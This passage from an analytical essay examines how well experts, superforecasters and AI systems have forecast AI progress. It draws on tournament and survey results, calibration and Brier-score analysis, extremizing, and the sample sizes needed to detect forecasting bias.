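Those scenario checks depend on conditional forecasts. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested models in about late 2025, the models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully understand conditional forecasting. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement, but would not guess whether current models were better or worse than an average smart person. Companies such as FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already sell conditional forecasts.

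In the 2024 tests, o1-mini failed the conditional check on 41% of the platform questions and 66% of the news questions. *Latent Coherence* (2026) describes a harder version of this check, in which a model must infer possible explanations from evidence and weigh them. If the model's direct forecast of an event differs from the weighted average of its forecasts under each explanation, the answer depends on how the analyst breaks up the question.

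Frontier models are not trained for this kind of consistency, but LawZero's proposed Scientist AI would be. It would learn to estimate the probabilities of statements, including explanations of the evidence, and its training would penalize contradictions among them. If the training worked, the direct answer and the weighted average would agree.

Even a perfect conditional forecast may not answer a planner's question. Suppose that a treaty limiting AI would halve the risk of catastrophe, but that governments are much more likely to sign one if they see signs of danger:

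| | Probability | Treaty signed | Catastrophe with treaty | Catastrophe without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of danger | 30% | 60% | 5% | 10% |
| No signs of danger | 70% | 10% | 1% | 2% |

Given a treaty, the chance that there were signs of danger is 72%, so the probability of catastrophe is 0.72 × 5% + 0.28 × 1% = 3.9%. Without a treaty, it is 0.16 × 10% + 0.84 × 2% = 3.3%. The conditional forecasts are coherent and accurate, but a planner who compares 3.9% with 3.3% would conclude that the treaty is harmful.

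Alexander suggests that models could approach the causal question by forecasting every combination of the relevant variables. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, too many for a human panel but feasible for a model. Here, splitting the forecast by signs of danger is enough to show that the treaty halves the risk. But the method depends on the analyst listing the right variables and on hundreds of conditional forecasts, each of which could be wrong.

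The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, to measure how much accuracy language models lose when a question becomes conditional or causal. Nobody can rerun history with and without a treaty, but researchers can replay a saved game many times to see how often each outcome occurs, or change one thing and see what follows. The loss may be different in the real world.

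## What resolved AI questions show, and how far it carries to distant ones

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AI in 2050. The nearest substitute is to score what similar people predicted for AI in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and then ask how much those scores reveal about forecasts for distant dates. Few AI questions have resolved, and most of them measure the same thing, which is how good the best language models have become.

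### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament over four months in 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament's 169 superforecasters and experts worked through four stages and were rewarded for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

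By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI outcomes that occurred. Three are benchmark scores: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (general knowledge) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth is gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025.

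| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did much better on AI, yet over all 38 questions the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. Questions about climate technology may partly explain the small gap. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both fields, which helped them on climate and hurt them on AI, so the tournament doesn't show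 that forecasters underestimate technology in general.

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual. That is a large gain, since a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The group median was slightly more accurate than the no-change algorithm and no more accurate than the trend algorithm. Many questions were about rare events that did not happen or numbers that move slowly, which suited these algorithms.

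### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

LEAP's first questions went out in the summer of 2025, so most have not reached their deadlines, but AI has already surpassed several forecasts. The table draws on Todd, the Forecasting Research Institute's report of its spring 2026 survey, and the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
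|---|---|---|
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of programming problems | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by 2030 | 33%, soon after the survey closed |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 8, 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
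| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |

The question about software tasks went out on April 20, 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR published a new result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model three days before the survey closed. The median expert had expected the record to rise by 1.9 hours over the rest of the year, and it rose by 84% of that amount within 18 days.

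However, a list like this exaggerates how often forecasters were too slow. If AI passes the level forecast for December in May, the forecast is already known to be too low, but a forecast that is too high can't be confirmed as such until December. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) measures this effect on Metaculus, using 435,259 forecasts of 2,018 yes-or-no events. Only 35 of the events had resolved early and had scheduled dates still in the future. Including them raised the share of events that happened, at any given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points. The distortion should be larger for LEAP, because many more of its questions are still open.

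The Olympiad question has the same flaw, because it asked for the year AI would win and so could resolve by mid-2025 only if AI had already won. The other three tournament results are better evidence because those questions asked for a benchmark score on a fixed date, so they would resolve on that date whether progress was fast or slow.

A survey by the website AI Digest also avoids the problem. Around the start of 2025 it asked 421 people about the end of that year. Epoch AI, which reviewed the results with the organizers, compares the median forecasts with what happened:

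| Quantity | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
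| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was too low on four of the five benchmarks, though far too low only on Cybench, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. Some of the starting scores were out of date by the time many people answered, because OpenAI's o3 had raised the records to 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench.

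The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The survey started from OpenAI's revenue as of August 2024, and Epoch AI puts the correct figure for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, but actual revenue grew almost fivefold.

Most people who took this survey came through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. They expected HLMI unusually early, with a median of 2030 compared with 2047 in the AI Impacts survey of researchers. Their median benchmark forecasts were about right, while those of the tournament's superforecasters and experts were too low. Both results use medians, so the difference comes from who answered and how far ahead they were forecasting. One survey isn't enough to separate these two explanations.

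### A million questions, mostly about other things

In October 2026, *PNAS* published a much larger test by Justin Dickerson, Michael Gilead and colleagues at Tel Aviv University. It covers 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, in twelve subject areas over ten years. The preprint, *The knowability of the future*, reports that the forecasts were well calibrated, even early on, when information was scarce.

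NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), a Russian-language news report on the study, adds that forecasts were already calibrated after the first quarter of a question's duration. They became more accurate later mainly because forecasters got better at telling events that would happen from those that would not. The platforms also consistently gave too much probability to events involving technology, military conflict and international relations, and too little to events involving elections.

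Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, objects that calibration is a poor standard. A sports market that gives every team a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated, because half of all teams win, but it tells nobody anything. He prefers the Brier score, which splits into three parts. If $N$ forecasts fall into groups, where group $k$ has $n_k$ forecasts of $p_k$ and a share $o_k$ of its events happen, and $o$ is the share of all events that happen, then

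$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (p_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (o_k - o)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{o(1-o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

A market that always gives 50% has no calibration error and no resolution, so it scores 0.25. A market that predicts every game with certainty and is wrong on 1% of them has a calibration error of 0.0001 and a resolution of 0.2401. It scores 0.01, which is far better, even though it is slightly less well calibrated.

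For AI forecasts, the bias on technology matters more than this objection, and it runs in the opposite direction to the misses on MATH and revenue. An analyst guided by the million questions would lower her probabilities for AI milestones, while the tournament results would lead her to raise them. One possible explanation is that many technology questions ask whether a company will do something by a deadline, and companies are often late, whereas a benchmark score depends on the best result from any company. Testing this would require separate figures for questions about AI capabilities.

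### Re-scoring the methods

The tournament's AI outcomes can also test extremizing, which should help when forecasters have separate evidence. The next table treats each outcome as a yes-or-no event that happened and uses $a = 1.73$, the value built into the AIA Forecaster.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Extremized | Experts | Extremized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 1.9% | 21.4% | 9.5% |
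| MMLU score | 7.2% | 1.2% | 25% | 13.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 8.4% | 43.5% | 38.9% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 0.15% | 8.6% | 1.6% |
| Average Brier score (lower is better) | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Average log score (closer to zero is better) | −2.60 | −4.34 | −1.55 | −2.36 |

Extremizing makes every forecast here worse. Any $a$ above 1 would do the same, because the standard formula then lowers every probability that starts below 50%, and these events all happened. An $a$ of 0.5 would have helped, raising the MATH forecasts to 24.3% and 34.3%, but no positive $a$ can move a forecast from one side of 50% to the other.

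The 2025 survey shows a milder version of this result. Respondents forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast of an increase was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. With $a = 1.73$ the forecasts become 67%, 74% and 19%. The first two improve, but the third gets worse by a larger amount, so the average Brier score worsens from 0.258 to 0.278.

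Choosing a different average would have changed little, because none of the averaging rules can exceed the highest forecast. The arithmetic average of the two groups' MATH forecasts is 15.4%, and the log-odds average is 14.3%. Using the experts' forecast alone gives 21.4%, which still scores worse than answering 50%. Some individuals in each group presumably gave higher probabilities, but an analyst in 2022 would have needed a reason to trust them more than everyone else.

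Coherentization does not target a bias that forecasters share. A forecaster who gives the MATH outcome 9.3% and its opposite 90.7% is already coherent, so coherentization leaves the forecast unchanged. If a panel contradicts itself by giving a milestone a 12% chance of arriving by 2024 and a 9% chance by 2025, minimizing squared distance sets both forecasts to 10.5%. If the milestone then arrives by 2024, the total Brier score improves only from 1.6025 to 1.6020, and each forecast is still almost 90 points too low.

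Repairing incoherent forecasts can make them less accurate. When scenario probabilities add up to more than 100%, repair lowers them all, including the probability of rapid progress, even if the panel already underestimates how fast AI will advance. Coherence weighting fails for a similar reason, since forecasters who share an error can still be consistent.

### A lasting bias or one surprise

The misses have two possible explanations. Forecasters may consistently underestimate AI progress, in which case their forecasts for 2040 probably underestimate it too. Or language models may have improved unexpectedly fast for a while, and that one surprise affected every question that measured them.

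The numbers alone can't decide between these. If the three benchmark outcomes were independent and the superforecasters' probabilities were right, all three would occur together with a probability of

$$0.093 \times 0.072 \times 0.201 = 0.13\%$$

or about 1 in 740. If a single cause settled all three, the probability could be as high as 7.2%, the smallest of them, since a combination can't be more likely than any of its parts. For the experts, the range runs from 2.3% to 21.4%. The same results could therefore be strong evidence of bias, or the kind of bad luck that a calibrated expert meets one time in five.

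Several facts suggest that the outcomes are closely linked. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld track those on the 2025 survey's other three benchmarks, perhaps because all five reflect one underlying capability. Todd traces many of his own errors to the speedup in progress after 2024. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to see that on a steady logarithmic trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%. He had corrected both errors by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved. Alexander adds that some of the experts he spoke to do not think AI forecasting has a special problem.

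The best evidence for a lasting bias is that the same error recurred. Forecasters should adjust after one surprise, but they underestimated the pace of progress in 2022, in late 2024, and again in 2025 and 2026, with a different panel each time. In a recent example, Todd reports that AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, two months before the Riemann proof. A year earlier, he had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. The two solutions are also linked, though, because they came from systems with similar abilities.

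If forecasters have a lasting bias, it is narrower than a general tendency to underestimate AI. Most expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. The 2025 survey overestimated public concern. "AI 2027" described very rapid progress, and its own team found that events have moved at 70–90% of that speed. Most panels were wrong about what the models would be able to do and how much customers would pay for them.

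### How many questions would settle it

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a panel is calibrated, so that $a = 1$, or underconfident enough to need $a = 1.5$. If the panel's pooled forecast is 80% on every question, the events should happen 80% of the time in one case and 88.9% in the other. With $p_0$ and $p_1$ for these two frequencies, she needs roughly

$$n = \left(\frac{1.64\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

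independent questions. This gives her a 5% chance of extremizing a calibrated panel and a 20% chance of missing an underconfident one.

| Pooled forecast | Frequency if $a = 1$ | Frequency if $a = 1.5$ | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 64.8% | about 650 |
| 80% | 80% | 88.9% | about 110 |
| 90% | 90% | 96.4% | about 100 |
| 95% | 95% | 98.8% | about 140 |

By symmetry, a forecast of 20% needs as many questions as one of 80%. The tournament had four AI outcomes.

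Comparing two forecasters can take even more questions. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* estimates that it takes over 1,000 hard questions to tell a good forecaster from a great one, and adds that Metaculus annuls about 8% of its questions, often because they turn out to be ambiguous. Metaculus' summer 2026 comparison of bots and professionals did not clearly separate the two teams. Wilson reports that if they were equally good, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance 93.5% of the time.

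A small sample can expose a large error. If a panel gives 10% to events that really happen half the time, eight independent questions are usually enough to detect the bias. The analyst concludes that the panel's forecasts are too low if three or more of the eight events happen. A calibrated panel would fail this test only 4% of the time, and the biased one would fail it 86% of the time. Determining whether $a$ should be 1 or 1.5 takes a much longer record.

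These counts assume independent questions. If the outcomes of $n$ questions have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, 110 questions are worth about nine, and no number of questions is ever worth more than ten. Asking about more benchmarks in the same year therefore soon stops helping.

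The only other way to get more information is to wait. Suppose outcomes within a year have a correlation of 0.3, and different years are independent. With ten questions a year, the analyst needs 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as many questions as she would if all outcomes were independent, or about 407, which would take 41 years. With a hundred questions a year, she would still need 34 years. Assuming that years are independent is also optimistic, since a trend that speeds up in one year may stay fast in the next.

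The correlations here are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for AI questions. The 2025 survey could supply a first estimate by showing whether the people who were too low on one benchmark were also too low on the others. But that pattern would describe individual forecasters, and the analyst needs to know how often the panel's errors on different questions have the same sign. Estimating that would take many more panels and years of data than exist.

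### Does short-range skill carry over?

Even a panel with a perfect record on one-year questions might do badly on thirty-year ones. The tournament asked about both, so its organizers could compare people's accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their forecasts of catastrophe by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most and least accurate quarters of participants did not differ consistently in their views about risk.

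Accurate and inaccurate people disagree about the long run in much the same way, so weighting them by their accuracy on the 38 questions would leave the group's estimate of long-run risk roughly unchanged. Short-range skill may still be useful at long range, but we can't test that yet because nobody knows the outcomes for 2100.

A modest link could also have gone unnoticed. Random error in the accuracy scores shrinks any correlation:

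$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

Reliability here is the share of variation in scores that comes from differences in skill rather than luck. If a record of 38 questions has a reliability of 25%, a true correlation of 0.3 appears as 0.15, about the smallest correlation distinguishable from zero in a sample of 169 people.

The 2025 survey supports the same conclusion. People who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally accurate on that year's questions, including the benchmarks, so the benchmark results barely favor either view. They are therefore weak evidence that HLMI is on track for 2030, which AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests one might naively conclude because the group was about right on benchmarks. People with different HLMI dates can forecast benchmarks equally well because,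 as Epoch AI explains, they can agree on next year's scores and disagree about how much the scores have to do with replacing human workers.

Three of the organizers' staff forecast under their own names and came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, also co-wrote the November 2026 forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. A good rank on a dozen linked questions about 2025 is some reason to listen to him about 2027. It is less reason to listen to him about 2050, when the answer may depend on politics, investment and physical work that the survey did not test.

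Prediction markets offer a little evidence on how the time horizon affects calibration. *Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline* describes a study by Lionel Page and Robert Clemen of 1,787 markets on the exchange Intrade, with more than 500,000 transactions. Prices were fairly well calibrated close to the deadline. More than 100 days before it, they were off by 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points, too low for likely events and too high for unlikely ones. Extremizing would correct this kind of error. One suggested cause is that traders dislike locking up money for years, which would not affect a survey. Also, 100 days is very short compared with the decades that AI forecasts cover.

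Many old long-range forecasts are too vague to score, which limits their use as a test. Open Philanthropy cites a 1964 prediction that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, which did not specify how accurate a reliable forecast must be. Existential risk forecasts are also hard to test, according to *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good stand-ins for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

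Why recent forecasts missed also matters more at long range. Suppose a panel expects one milestone in 3 years and another in 30. If AI progresses 1.5 times as fast as the panel assumes, the milestones arrive after 2 years and 20 years. If progress instead jumped ahead by one year and then returned to the expected speed, they arrive after 2 years and 29 years. Both explanations produce the same one-year miss on the first milestone, so we can't distinguish them using resolved questions with short deadlines, but their dates for the second milestone differ by nine years.

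The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%. The experts' log score will be 2.2 points better than the superforecasters' if he does, and 0.08 points worse if he does not. The result will be informative mainly if he does, and even then it will be evidence from a single question.

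### Correcting for past bias

An analyst who believes in a lasting bias can correct for it by multiplying the odds of faster progress by some factor $c > 1$. Unlike extremizing, this always moves forecasts towards faster progress. Setting $c = 3$ would have raised the superforecasters' 9.3% for MATH to 23.5%, and the experts' 21.4% to 45%.

Choosing $c$ is the hard part. All four AI outcomes in the tournament happened, so a larger $c$ always improves the score on them, and the best-fitting value is infinite. Fitting $c$ to the technology questions from the *PNAS* study would give a value below 1, because the platforms overestimated those events. The choice therefore depends on the analyst's judgment about which past questions most resemble hers.

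She can at least compare how much she would lose by being wrong in each direction. In mid-2026, before anyone knew the outcome, forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Setting $c = 3$ raises this to 13.6%. Suppose the true probability was 5% if the bias had ended and 13.6% if it had not. The table shows how much expected log score she would lose with each choice, compared with knowing the true probability.

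| Forecast | Loss if the bias has ended | Loss if it persists |
|---|---|---|
| No correction: 5% | 0 | 0.055 |
| Half the correction in log-odds: 8.4% | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| Full correction: 13.6% | 0.040 | 0 |

The full correction does better than no correction if the chance that the bias persists is above about 43%. If that chance is 50%, half the correction gives an average loss of 0.012, compared with 0.020 for the full correction and 0.027 for none. An analyst who can't tell a lasting bias from a single surprise therefore has reason to make a partial correction.

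A safer way to choose $c$ is to fit it on one period and test it on another. A factor of 3, chosen with the tournament in mind, would have lowered the average Brier score of the 2025 survey's three forecasts about OpenAI's risk ratings from 0.258 to 0.083. But the same survey's forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and public concern were already too high, so a general upward correction would have made both worse. Metaculus users' early underconfidence mostly disappeared later, so a correction fitted to their early forecasts could also have made later ones worse.

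Forecasters also correct themselves. Todd had changed his method by the end of 2025, and LEAP's panelists have since raised their estimates of AI's impact. Adjusting their current forecasts with a correction fitted to their 2025 answers would correct the same errors twice. The correction should be fitted to their most recent resolved forecasts, which are always short-range.
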